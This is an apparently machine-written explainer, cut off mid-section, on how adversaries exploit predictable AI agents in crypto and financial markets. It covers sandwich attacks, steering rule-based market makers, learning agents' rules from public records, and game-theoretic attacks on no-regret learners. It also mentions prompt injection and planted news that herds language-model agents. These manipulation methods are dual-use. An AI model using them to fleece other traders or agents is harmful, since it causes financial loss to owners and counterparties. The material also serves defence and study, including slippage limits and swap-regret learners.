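# How adversaries exploit predictable AI agents in markets and on online platforms

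## Predictable agents and the ways an opponent gains from them

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as trades or posts, without a person approving each one. Some agents follow a few fixed rules, while others use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to make each decision. Both kinds may react to the same situation in the same way each time, and an opponent who works out the pattern can profit from it without breaking into any system.

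Ye, Xu and Wu (2026), in *When AI Agents Meet MEV*, model the simplest kind of trading bot. (MEV stands for maximal extractable value, roughly the profit available to whoever can influence the order of transactions on a blockchain.) The bot checks prices at fixed intervals, trades whenever the gap between two markets exceeds a threshold, and always trades the same amount. Suppose it spends $10,000 on a token priced at $1,000, in a pool that holds 1,000 tokens and $1 million. The pool sets its price by a common public formula that keeps the product of the two holdings constant. Without interference, the bot would receive 9.90 tokens. But an opponent who has learned the rule sees that the gap has just crossed the threshold and spends $50,000 in the pool first, which pushes the price up. The bot's $10,000 now buys only 8.98 tokens and pushes the price up further. The opponent then sells all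 the tokens it bought and ends $934 ahead, before fees. Traders call this a sandwich attack, meaning one trade just before the victim's order and a reverse trade just after it. The dollar figures are illustrative, but the sequence of trades comes from the model.

In a simulation by Ye and colleagues, an attacker used a bot's last 20 trades to predict the next one, estimating its timing from a median and its route by majority vote. Both predictions were right every time, which is unsurprising because the script had the bot trade about every ten periods without any noise. The simulation shows that an attacker can learn the behavior of an agent this regular with little data and simple methods, but it doesn't measure how many live agents are this regular.

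The link between what the bot observes (a gap above the threshold) and what it does (a $10,000 purchase) is a regularity, meaning that it is stable and an outsider can learn it. The opponent is an adversary, meaning a person or program that gains from the agent's loss or aims to cause it. Some writers use "agent" only for systems that run on language models. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats to such systems, calls fixed-rule bots "programmatic traders" and excludes them. Exploitation works in much the same way for both kinds, but the evidence differs, and a result about a scripted bot does not carry over to a language model without further work.

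### Markets and platforms in brief

Many exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell, each at a stated price. Offers at the best price trade first, and among offers at the same price, the earliest trades first. A market maker is a trader that continuously offers both to buy and to sell. If it offers to buy at 99.90 and to sell at 100.10, it earns 0.20 on each pair of trades, provided the price does not move against it between them. Its offers add to the market's liquidity, the amount that others can trade quickly without moving the price much.

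An automated market maker does the same job with a formula and a pool of two assets, like the pool in the example. A $10,000 purchase moves the price in that pool by about 2 per cent. In a pool a hundred times larger, it would move the price by about 0.02 per cent, and a sandwich attack of the same size would earn almost nothing.

Orders to such a pool are sent as blockchain transactions. Unless the sender uses a private route, anyone can read the pending transaction until a block includes it, so an adversary can see the order without having to forecast it. An adversary who has learned the agent's trading rule gets earlier warning and can anticipate even hidden orders. Senders usually protect themselves with a slippage tolerance, which limits how much worse than the quoted price the final price can be. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the order in the example fails unless the bot gets at least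 9.80 tokens, and the most an opponent can take by sandwiching it falls from $934 to about $101.

Token approvals and account suspensions also affect what an agent can lose. Before a pool's contract (the blockchain program that runs the pool) can collect the bot's dollars, the bot must grant a token approval, which is permission to move a stated amount of a token out of its wallet. The permission remains after the trade unless the trade uses it up or the owner revokes it. Account suspension is the usual penalty on exchanges, shops and social networks. The operator disables the account temporarily or permanently, often after an automatic alert or complaints from other users.

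### Anticipating, steering and provoking

The sandwich is a case of anticipation, in which the adversary knows what the agent will do and roughly when, and trades ahead of it. Sometimes the agent's first step reveals its second. Ye and colleagues describe an agent that buys a token on one blockchain and moves it over a "bridge" to sell on another. The transfer is public at once, but this kind of arbitrage takes 242 seconds on average, according to measurements they cite, so the adversary can know about the sale some four minutes before the agent can make it. Agents that keep tokens on both chains finish in about 9 seconds, which leaves the adversary much less time to act.

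Steering an agent, which means supplying the input that produces a known response, requires more of the adversary but can be more profitable. For example, a market maker might raise both its buying and selling prices by a fixed step after every purchase, however small. Someone who already holds the shares can buy one share at a time until the prices have climbed, then sell a large lot to the market maker at the inflated price. Two day traders in Norway beat the quoting robot of the broker Timber Hill in roughly this way. The adversary no longer has to wait for the right moment and can repeat the trades for as long as the market maker follows the same rule.

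One input may also affect many agents at once. Mao and colleagues warn of the possibility of "adversarial herding", in which agents that run on similar language models read the same news in the same way, so a planted story could set off the same trade in all of them. Each trade can lie within the limits set by the agent's owner, so permission checks on single agents do not catch the herding.

In the remaining case, the adversary triggers a response that a platform punishes, and can gain from the punishment even if the response itself earns it nothing. A rival seller gains when a competing agent loses its account, and so does a person whom a posting agent keeps criticising. Ordinary conduct can break a venue's rules. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that every conduct alert in 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two Claude models was a self-match, in which a trader's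 buy order meets its own sell order. Market surveillance looks for self-matches because they can fake trading volume. The models produced these alerts while doing their trading tasks, so the result does not show whether an outsider could trigger them on purpose.

### How outsiders learn a rule

An opponent can most easily learn how an agent behaves from a public record. On Hyperliquid, a large exchange for crypto derivatives that runs its order book on a blockchain, every order, cancellation and trade carries a lasting wallet address, though one person may control several wallets. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, rebuilt the order book for July 2026 from 17.1 billion messages and ranked wallets by how far prices moved in their favour after they traded. The ranking persisted from one ten-day window to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Adding the live activity of the top-ranked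 wallets to a standard price forecast raised the share of one-second price variation explained from 10.88 to 12.31 per cent. Zhai did not try to predict a given wallet's next order, which is a different task, but the data for it is free to anyone who runs a node.

Some traders reveal even more by using Hyperliquid's scheduled order, which splits a large trade into regular slices. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) explains that the order's direction, size and duration become public the moment the trader submits it. The exchange BitMEX already advertises a product built on such records, a leaderboard of Hyperliquid traders whom its customers can copy or "reverse copy" (automatically bet against).

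Language-model agents have also traded publicly. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran on Hyperliquid, anyone could identify each bot's wallet, and a website listed the latest trades, according to the news outlet Blockworks. When Blockworks reported this, the Gemini bot had made 48 trades and the DeepSeek bot six. Twenty trades were enough against the scripted bot of Ye and colleagues. An agent that weighs each situation afresh would presumably require more than 20, and the DeepSeek bot had made far fewer.

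*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two different internal models can fit everything an observer has seen and still lead to different decisions once conditions change. For scripted agents, the resulting loss of accuracy can be modest. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a method called ROTE used 20 steps of an agent's movements to infer programs that would explain them, then used those programs to predict the agent's next ten actions in a new environment. Its predictions were less accurate there than in the original setting but more accurate than those of rival methods.

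An adversary can use small probes to learn how an agent responds to situations missing from the record of its past behavior. It might place a one-share order to see whether the agent's quote moves, or send an account a mildly rude message to see how it replies. Each probe takes little money or effort, and getting the same response repeatedly is good evidence that the agent follows a rule.

If the code is open, an outsider can read the rule, as with the pricing formula of an automated market maker. Open code reveals less about a language-model agent. OpenClaw, a widely known framework that connects language models to crypto wallets, is open source, but the trading decisions come from whichever model the owner plugs in. To predict those decisions, an adversary can rent the same model and experiment with it in private.

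An adversary could try to predict an agent by renting a copy of the same model. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave many separate copies of six language models the same choice in a game with two roles. When the models reasoned before answering, two copies of the same model agreed at least 83 per cent of the time in the first role, in every version of the game but one. In the second role, agreement ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the prizes. But all the copies saw identical wording, and wording affected their choices. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either option, models in the first role nearly always chose the one listed first. An adversary who has the model but not the owner's prompt may therefore learn to expect the wrong choice.

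### Exploitability

In game theory, exploitability measures how much an agent can lose by following a rule its opponent knows. It is how much worse the agent does against its best-informed opponent than it could have guaranteed itself. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. The value is the best average result a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

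The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players simultaneously show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the agent plays heads with probability *p*. Against an opponent who always shows tails, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and loses with probability *p*, for an average of 1 − 2*p*. Against one who always shows heads, its average is 2*p* − 1. An opponent who knows *p* picks whichever is worse for the agent, so the agent loses |2*p* − 1| per round on average. The agent could guarantee an average of zero by playing heads exactly half the time. Zero is therefore the value of the game, and the agent's exploitability is |2*p* − 1|, which is 0 at *p* = 0.5, 0.2 at *p* = 0.6, and the whole stake of 1 at *p* = 1.

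An opponent can also spot a small bias quickly. If *p* is 0.6, an opponent who only counts heads and tails will see a majority of heads about 85 per cent of the time after 25 rounds, and about 97 per cent of the time after 100. Once the opponent sees that majority, it shows tails every round and gains 0.2 a round on average.

Real games are too large for this arithmetic, but an adversary can train against the agent instead. Once the agent's behaviour is fixed, its opponent faces an ordinary one-player learning problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used this fact in *Approximate Exploitability* to build opponents for particular programs. One of their test agents played Leduc poker, a toy version of poker. It lost 0.72 units a game to a strong general-purpose player and about 2.2, averaged over the two seats, to an opponent that had trained specifically against it with access to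 its choice probabilities. A respectable record against good players is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from an opponent trained to exploit it.

As Timbers and colleagues point out, the measure gives the same score to a chess program that always resigns and a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play. To a designer, the second is obviously better, and the amount of training an opponent needs to find a weakness matters as much as the loss it causes.

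Language models do badly in games of this type. Foster used a version of matching pennies in which one of the matching player's prizes grows up to fourfold. That player should still choose each option half the time, because its mix has to leave the opponent with no better option, and the opponent's prizes have not changed. With the largest prize on offer, and reasoning step by step without a tool for drawing random numbers, all six models chose the option that carried that prize in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In many of the replies that Foster read, the model worked out the correct mix and then settled on one option anyway, in one case writing, "But since I have to pick one". Foster then used half of each model's answers to choose the opponent's best strategy and scored that strategy on the other half. It earned 16 to 56 per cent more than an opponent gets in equilibrium, where neither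 side can do better by changing its own play. The prizes were hypothetical and no live opponent was learning as it played, so these figures measure how much an opponent could gain.

Habits can also depend on the last result. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that in rock-paper-scissors, models trained further to be helpful assistants tended to become more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

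### Attacks that need no regularity

Stealing an agent's private key, the secret that signs its transactions, is not exploitation of a predictable agent, because the thief can empty the wallet whatever the agent's habits are. The same is true of using a contract bug that lets anyone withdraw funds.

Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read, is harder to classify. Mao and colleagues classify a news article with a concealed command as an attack on the agent's integrity, and fake news that sets off correlated trading as market manipulation. The fake news is steering, because it contains no command and the agent draws the conclusion it always draws. A concealed command counts as steering only when the attack relies on a response that the agent reliably gives, for instance when the adversary has checked that an agent approves any token transfer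 that arrives in a certain format.

### Why owners want predictable agents

Erratic behavior could make an agent harder to exploit, but it would also make the agent less useful to its owner. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its standards from aviation and nuclear power, where flight software and reactor protection must respond the same way every time. The paper counts it as a fault if a second run of the same task ends differently, since users lose trust, costs become hard to budget, and an auditor checking compliance has a different sequence of actions to follow each time.

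Rabanser and colleagues score consistent outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Apart from the square, this is the formula for the loss in matching pennies, although *p* in the game is the probability of choosing an action. When *p* is one half, both formulas give zero, which is the best possible result in the game but the worst possible score for consistency. Their study does not consider adversaries. A fund that has to buy 10,000 shares by the close needs to be sure that it will buy the full amount and stay within its spending limit. It has much less need for the timing of each purchase to be predictable, so it can use a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

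## Game theory: exploiting an agent whose learning rule is known

An agent that learns from its results can be exploited by an opponent who knows its learning rule, just as a bot that always trades the same way loses to anyone who has worked out its rule. The opponent can influence the results the agent learns from, accept poor returns for a while, and profit once the agent has learned to make choices that favor the opponent. The evidence for this is a set of theorems about algorithms that update by an explicit formula. The theorems apply to an agent built on a language model only if its choices satisfy the same definitions.

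### The learner and the optimizer

In the standard model, two players play the same game for *T* rounds. One, the learner, chooses each action based on how well its possible actions have done so far. The other, the optimizer, knows the game and the learner's rule, and plans its moves over all *T* rounds to earn as much as it can.

Regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. A learner that earned 40 when its best fixed action would have earned 55 has a regret of 15. A "no-regret" algorithm guarantees that expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, so the average per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does, though total regret may still grow.

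No deterministic learning rule can guarantee that its average payoff will approach that of the best fixed action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. An opponent who can predict the learner's next action sets that action's payoff to 0 and every other action's payoff to 1, so the learner earns nothing. Over *T* rounds, the learner must have chosen at least one action no more than half the time, and always playing that action would have earned at least *T*/2.

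Learning algorithms therefore randomise. Multiplicative weights, one of the best known, tracks the total *U* that each action would have earned if the learner had played it in every round so far. It then plays each action with probability proportional to e^(η*U*), where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, an action 20 points ahead of another is about 7.4 times as likely to be played.

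Multiplicative weights and many other popular no-regret algorithms are what Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call mean-based. A mean-based rule plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's running total is more than γ*T* below the highest, where γ shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The rule's randomness gives little protection, because an opponent who knows the learner's payoffs can compute the same totals and, unless the leading totals are close, predict the learner's next action with near certainty.

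Theorists judge whether the optimizer is gaining from the way the agent learns by comparing the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value, *V*. This is the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a mixed one, when the agent plays its best response to that strategy.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an optimizer can secure almost its Stackelberg value *V* per round against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition on the game. The optimizer repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. A learner that kept playing any other action would build up regret. The optimizer can't earn significantly more than *V* per round against a no-regret learner if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two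 actions. But in some games where the learner has at least three actions and uses a mean-based rule, the optimizer can earn much more.

### Training the learner, then switching

Deng and colleagues prove this with a small game. In each cell below, the first number is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's. The table uses 0.1 for a payoff that, in the paper, shrinks as *T* grows.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
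|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, for a payoff of 2, but it cannot achieve this by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner chooses. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

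Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest running total, breaking ties in the optimizer's favor. This is a simplified mean-based rule, and Hartline analyses the game with a similar simplification.

- **Rounds 1 to 500.** The optimizer plays Top. Left gains 0.1 a round for the learner, Mid loses 1, and Right stays at 0. The learner plays Left throughout and the optimizer earns nothing. By the end, the totals for Left, Mid and Right are 50, −500 and 0.
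- **Rounds 501 to 550.** The optimizer switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 a round, but it has a lead of 50 to use up, so the learner stays with it. The optimizer still earns nothing. The totals reach 0, −450 and 0.
- **Rounds 551 to 1,000.** Left falls below Right, and the learner moves to Right. Mid would be the better reply, since it pays 1 against Bottom, but it is still climbing out of the hole that the first 500 rounds dug for it. The optimizer collects 2 in each of the 450 rounds.

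The optimizer ends with 900, or 0.9 a round, in a game where commitment would have earned it 0. The learner ends with 0. Its regret, the measure by which it judges success, is also 0, because its best fixed actions, Mid and Right, would have earned 0 too.

Multiplicative weights shifts gradually toward the leading action instead of jumping to it, so the optimizer loses more during the training phase. With a learning rate of 0.033, a common choice for a game of this length and size, the learner keeps trying Right for much of the first phase, and the optimizer loses 2 each time. The optimizer's expected total over the same 1,000 rounds drops to about 480. In longer games these losses matter less, and Deng and colleagues show that the optimizer's average payoff approaches 1 per round against every mean-based learner.

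### Swap regret as protection

The learner could have noticed its mistake by checking whether another action would have done better in the rounds when it played Right. In those 450 rounds, Mid would have earned it 450. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing every use of one action with another, given the best set of such replacements. In the example, regret is 0 and swap regret is 450.

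Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than *T*, no optimizer can earn significantly more than *V* per round. In the rounds when the learner played Right, for example, the optimizer's choices formed some mixture of Top and Bottom. Low swap regret means that Right was close to a best response to that mixture. The optimizer therefore earned little more in those rounds than it could have by committing to the mixture, and committing earns at most *V* per round. The same holds for the learner's other actions.

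A learner of this kind in effect keeps separate running totals for each action it plays. As Hartline explains, when it first moves to Right, the totals for Right start from zero. Each round in which the optimizer plays Bottom then counts in favour of Mid, and the old losses from Mid no longer outweigh this. The learner soon moves to Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 a round instead of gaining the 2 it expected. An adversary that misjudges the learner's rule can lose heavily from the attack.

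Designers can add this protection to an existing algorithm, because Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. According to *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024), Mansour and others proved in 2022 that a learner must have low swap regret to cap the optimizer's payoff at the Stackelberg value in every standard game.

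### A seller that takes the whole surplus

The research began with an auction in which the learner can lose everything it might have gained. Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer, the learner. In their example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer half of the time, 0.50 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.50. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

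Against a mean-based buyer, the seller can do better by allowing only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing, and a bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 for the last 600. For each value the item may have, the buyer keeps a separate running total of the gains from bidding 1. When the item is worth 0.25, bidding 1 gains 0.25 a round in the first half and loses 0.75 a round in the second, so the total stays positive until round 800. When the item is worth 0.50, the total stays positive until round 1,200. When it is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money. The seller collects 1 in every round from 601 to 800. After that, the buyer no longer bids 1 when the item is worth 0.25, so the seller collects 1 in about half of the remaining 400 rounds, for a total of about 400.

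With more possible bids and careful timing, the seller can bring its revenue arbitrarily close to the item's full value to the buyer (600 in the example), leaving the buyer with almost nothing. The seller does not need to know how often each value occurs, because the same auction works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers and a seller who does not know their precise algorithms.

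Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that this auction is odd. It works only because the buyer learns from the free rounds to bid more than the item is worth. In the usual formats for selling advertising space, bidding above one's value never helps, so a buyer can rule it out. The seller can then no longer take everything, but it can still earn more than it would by charging the fixed price. In the example, it refuses bids below 0.50 for the first 400 rounds and accepts 0.25 after that, which earns it 350.

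The same paper gives a defence, in which the buyer compares its results with those it would have had by bidding as though the item were worth less. When the item is worth 0.50, such a buyer would find that its own policy for a value of 0.25, which stopped buying at round 800, had done better. Against this rule, the seller gains almost nothing by departing from the best fixed price.

It is unclear how many real bidders are open to the attack. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing's advertising auctions, which found most bidders' behaviour consistent with no-regret learning. But both the exploitable rules and the safer one have no regret, so the finding does not show which kind bidders use. The risk also depends on the auction. Rubinstein and Zhao studied an optimizer that bids against the learner in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They found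 that a mean-based rule is safe if the item's value to the learner is fixed and publicly known, but that if the value is private and changes from round to round, the optimizer can earn much more than the Stackelberg value in some auctions.

### When both sides gain from a manipulable rule

A learning rule that an opponent can manipulate can still benefit the learner. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) cites earlier work on contracts, where an employer sets the pay and a worker learns how to respond. In some of these settings, both sides do better when the worker uses a manipulable rule. The optimizer pursues its own payoff, but the outcome it steers towards may also suit the learner.

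Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore ask which algorithms are Pareto-optimal, a weaker standard than being the best. They assume the learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible optimizer and significantly better against at least one, and an algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other dominates it. Every algorithm with low swap regret is Pareto-optimal, but in some games multiplicative weights is not, so an owner using it could switch to a better algorithm without doing significantly worse against any opponent.

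Some algorithms without low swap regret also pass. The paper describes each algorithm by its "menu", the set of average outcomes that an optimizer could bring about against it. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every no-regret algorithm contains it. A designer who expects friendly counterparties can start from this common menu and add outcomes that might benefit both sides, as long as they do not change the learner's set of worst outcomes. This approach is useful for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or customers. It is much less useful against an opponent that wants the agent to lose, because that opponent will not choose the outcomes that help both.

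### How hard it is to find the best attack

An adversary may know a learner's rule exactly and still be unable to compute the best way to exploit it. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a near-optimal sequence of moves against multiplicative weights in every game. The shortfall from the best possible payoff grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round doesn't fade in longer games. The proof translates a version of the travelling-salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, into a game against the learner. A fast algorithm that could play this game nearly perfectly could also find tours closer to the shortest than any fast algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ,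 but nobody has proved it.

The theorem offers an agent's owner little reassurance. It concerns the best attack in the hardest games, where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, but an adversary needs only a profitable attack. In the three-action game above, an adversary can profit by switching once, halfway through. Researchers have also found efficient strategies for particular settings, such as auctions and contracts.

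### Zero-sum games

Many contests over price are close to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, the theorem of Deng and colleagues limits the optimizer to the value of the game plus an amount that grows more slowly than *T*. That extra amount can still be worth having. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, studied a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights and found that the best attack is to play one well-chosen strategy throughout, which an efficient algorithm can find. The total gain over the value of the game is at most ln(*m*)/η, where *m* is the number of the learner's actions and η is its learning rate. With ten actions and a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is about 230 units.

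Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, extend the analysis to a whole family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights, and identify two ways to gain:

- The optimizer can play a fixed safe strategy and wait. The learner has to find out which of its actions are poor, and it pays while it does so. The gain is proportional to the number of poor actions divided by η, so a slow learner loses more.
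- The optimizer can alternate between strategies so that the learner is always reacting to the previous move. In randomly drawn games this gain is, with high probability, at least of the order of η*T*, so a fast learner loses more.

In rock-paper-scissors, the fixed strategy earns nothing because every reply to an even mixture is equally good, but alternation still earns a profit. The learner loses least when η is about 1/√*T*, and its total loss is then on the order of √*T*. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, that is about 100 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round, and about 0.001 a round over a million rounds. A trader with thin margins might notice a loss of 0.01 a round, but both losses are far smaller than those in the auction.

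### Several learners, and learners with budgets

Low swap regret protects a single learner facing a single optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where many sellers use pricing algorithms and the marketplace's owner sets the rules. Even if every seller's algorithm has low swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. Two algorithms that randomise independently can still become correlated over time, for example if both choose one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds.

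Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that jointly protect the sellers if all of them take part. The algorithms must compute an equilibrium in every round, which can take impractically long in large games. The researchers prove that in general no efficient alternative exists unless PPAD ⊆ FBPP, which would mean that a fast randomised algorithm could find such equilibria. The sellers could avoid this difficulty by sharing private random numbers, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what competitors can share.

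An agent that buys advertising has a fixed budget, so money it spends now is unavailable later, and no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every opponent. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) analyses the simple method that large advertising platforms use. The agent bids a multiple of what each item is worth to it, raising the multiple after spending too little and lowering it after spending too much. The rule involves no randomness, so a rival who knows the agent's values and spending can predict every bid.

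Yet in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the rival gains very little from this knowledge. Fikioris and colleagues compare the rival's earnings with a version of the Stackelberg value that allows for budgets and lets the rival spend heavily in one phase and sparingly in another. Over *T* rounds, the rival can exceed this benchmark by at most on the order of *T*^(2/3), so the excess per round becomes negligible as *T* grows. The result assumes that any item with positive value to the agent is worth more than a tiny fraction of its value to the rival. Without that assumption, the rival's gain can grow almost in proportion to *T*.

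A predictable agent is therefore not always exploitable, but this exception depends on the structure of the auction. A companion paper, *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026), shows that no deterministic learner is safe in every game. In matching pennies, an optimizer that simulates such a learner wins every round instead of the expected half. Randomising is not always enough either. In one game with three actions on each side, a standard learner that adjusts its probabilities step by step has low regret over every stretch of rounds, yet the optimizer earns 1/2 per round, above its Stackelberg value of 1/3. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for the learner that keeps the optimizer's earnings close to the benchmark in every game with budgets. The algorithm makes randomised forecasts of the optimizer's play and responds to them as well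 as the learner's budget allows.

### What the opponent has to know, and for how long

These models assume that the optimizer knows a lot. In the three-action game, it must know the learner's payoffs to calculate when Left will lose its lead, and the number of rounds remaining to choose when to switch. An adversary can guess the payoffs of a profit-maximising trading bot more easily than those of an agent that posts on a social network. The optimizer does not need to know the learner's exact formula, since the same schedule of moves works against every mean-based rule. It also does not need to see the learner's random draws, or even watch the learner, because it can fix the schedule in advance.

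The optimizer also relies on the learner keeping the same rule and memory to the end. The seller in the auction gives away 600 items before it earns anything. If the buyer's owner replaced the algorithm or cleared its running totals at round 600, the seller would get nothing in return. The models do not include an owner who intervenes, though few owners leave an agent untouched while it loses money for hundreds of rounds.

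Short games do not necessarily favour the learner, however, because its guarantees are also about the long run. For multiplicative weights with three actions, Hartline's bound allows an average regret of up to 21 per cent of the payoff range after 100 rounds and 2.1 per cent after 10,000. Low swap regret can also take a long time to protect the learner. In another of Hartline's examples, the optimizer earns 1 if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns 0.01 if it plays Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner that responds best will play Right if there is any chance of Up. But a learner whose average swap regret is still 0.005 a round could be playing Left every time against an optimizer that plays Up half the time. The optimizer would then earn 0.5 a round, although the learner loses only 0.005 by not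 switching to Right.

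## Market theory: when foreseeable trades attract predators and when they attract willing counterparties

Some agents have to trade even when others know what they are about to do. A fund may have to trade on a published date, and a bot may have to sell once its losses reach a set limit. Economists have two opposing theories about how other traders respond. In one, they sell before the forced seller does and buy back at a lower price, at its expense. In the other, they buy from the seller, which gets a better price because it announced the sale. Economists developed both theories for human traders and investment firms, but neither depends on whether a person or a program places the order.

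### A forced sale with and without a predator

Suppose a trader must sell 10 units of an asset priced at 100. Each unit sold lowers the price by 1, each unit bought raises it by 1, and all units in a trade settle at the price after that trade. If the trader sells two lots of 5, it gets 95 a unit for the first lot and 90 for the second, a total of 925. Suppose a predator learns of the sale, sells 5 units before the trader starts, and buys them back after the trader finishes.

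| Trade | New price | Forced seller | Predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator sells 5 | 95 | | +475 |
| Seller sells 5 | 90 | +450 | |
| Seller sells 5 | 85 | +425 | |
| Predator buys 5 | 90 | | −450 |
| **Total** | | **875** | **+25** |

The price dips to 85 and ends at 90, where it would have ended anyway. The seller is 50 worse off, but the predator gains only 25. The other 25 goes to the market's other buyers, who still end up with 10 units but pay a net 900 for them instead of 925. This split comes from trading in lots of 5. If everyone traded in tiny pieces, the seller would still lose 50 (receiving 900 instead of 950), and the predator would gain all 50.

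### Why the others sell too, then buy back

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market with a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors. The large traders all hold an asset priced below what it will eventually pay, and each can hold only a limited amount. The long-term investors buy more only if the price falls, and they do not try to forecast price swings. Then one or more of the large traders get into trouble and must sell everything, perhaps because a lender demands more collateral or their own risk rules require it. The other large traders learn who has to sell.

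These other traders want to own more of the asset in the end, but they sell first because they know that the price will keep falling for as long as the forced sale lasts, which lets them buy back later for less. In one of the paper's examples, two traders hold 8 shares each, can hold up to 10, and face a price of 116. When one has to sell, the second sells its own 8 shares at the same time, and together they push the price down to 100. The second trader then buys 10 shares and the price settles at 110, so it had overshot by 10. The forced seller receives 864 for its shares, whereas it would have received 896 if it had sold in secret.

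A lone predator can wait until the forced sale is over before buying. Competing predators start buying sooner, because each wants to buy before the others drive the price back up, so the price falls less. In another example, a third of the large traders are in distress, and the large traders' total holdings and capacity stay the same however many of them there are. The overshoot is 3.3 with two predators, 0.8 with six and about 0.3 with 18, and it approaches zero as the number grows. The forced seller still gets less than it would from a secret sale, because the price drops before it has sold most of its shares.

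Predation does not happen if the other traders have enough room to buy. If one of three large traders is in distress, the other two start buying immediately, provided each trader held less than half its position limit when the trouble began. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that announcing the sale would then help the seller, but they also show that traders will not normally keep that much capacity free, because it earns nothing until there is a crisis. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the three will get into trouble, and everyone would then learn the size of its position, each trader fills 95 per cent of its limit beforehand.

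Predators can also cause the distress they profit from. If a trader has to sell once its wealth falls to a certain level, others can push the price down by selling until its wealth reaches that level. Brunnermeier and Pedersen see something similar in the stock market crash of 1987, when institutions following "portfolio insurance" strategies sold mechanically as prices fell and more aggressive traders sold in anticipation. They advise traders to keep their risk rules confidential and flexible. A bot with a fixed stop-loss, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, is open to the same attack, and so is a liquidity vault that has to take over other traders' failing positions.

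### The case for announcing a trade

Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, take a much more favourable view of predictable trades. In "sunshine trading", someone trading only to raise or invest money announces the size of the order in advance. They find that this typically lowers the announcer's costs, for two reasons.

One way that announcing a trade can attract willing counterparties is by showing that the trade is not based on private information. Suppose one seller in five knows that an asset priced at 100 is really worth 95. A market maker that cannot tell the sellers apart must bid 99 to break even, but it can bid 100 to a seller it is sure has no private information. Other sellers may get a lower price as a result. If half of the uninformed sellers identify themselves, informed sellers make up a third of the rest, and the bid to that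 group falls to about 98.33.

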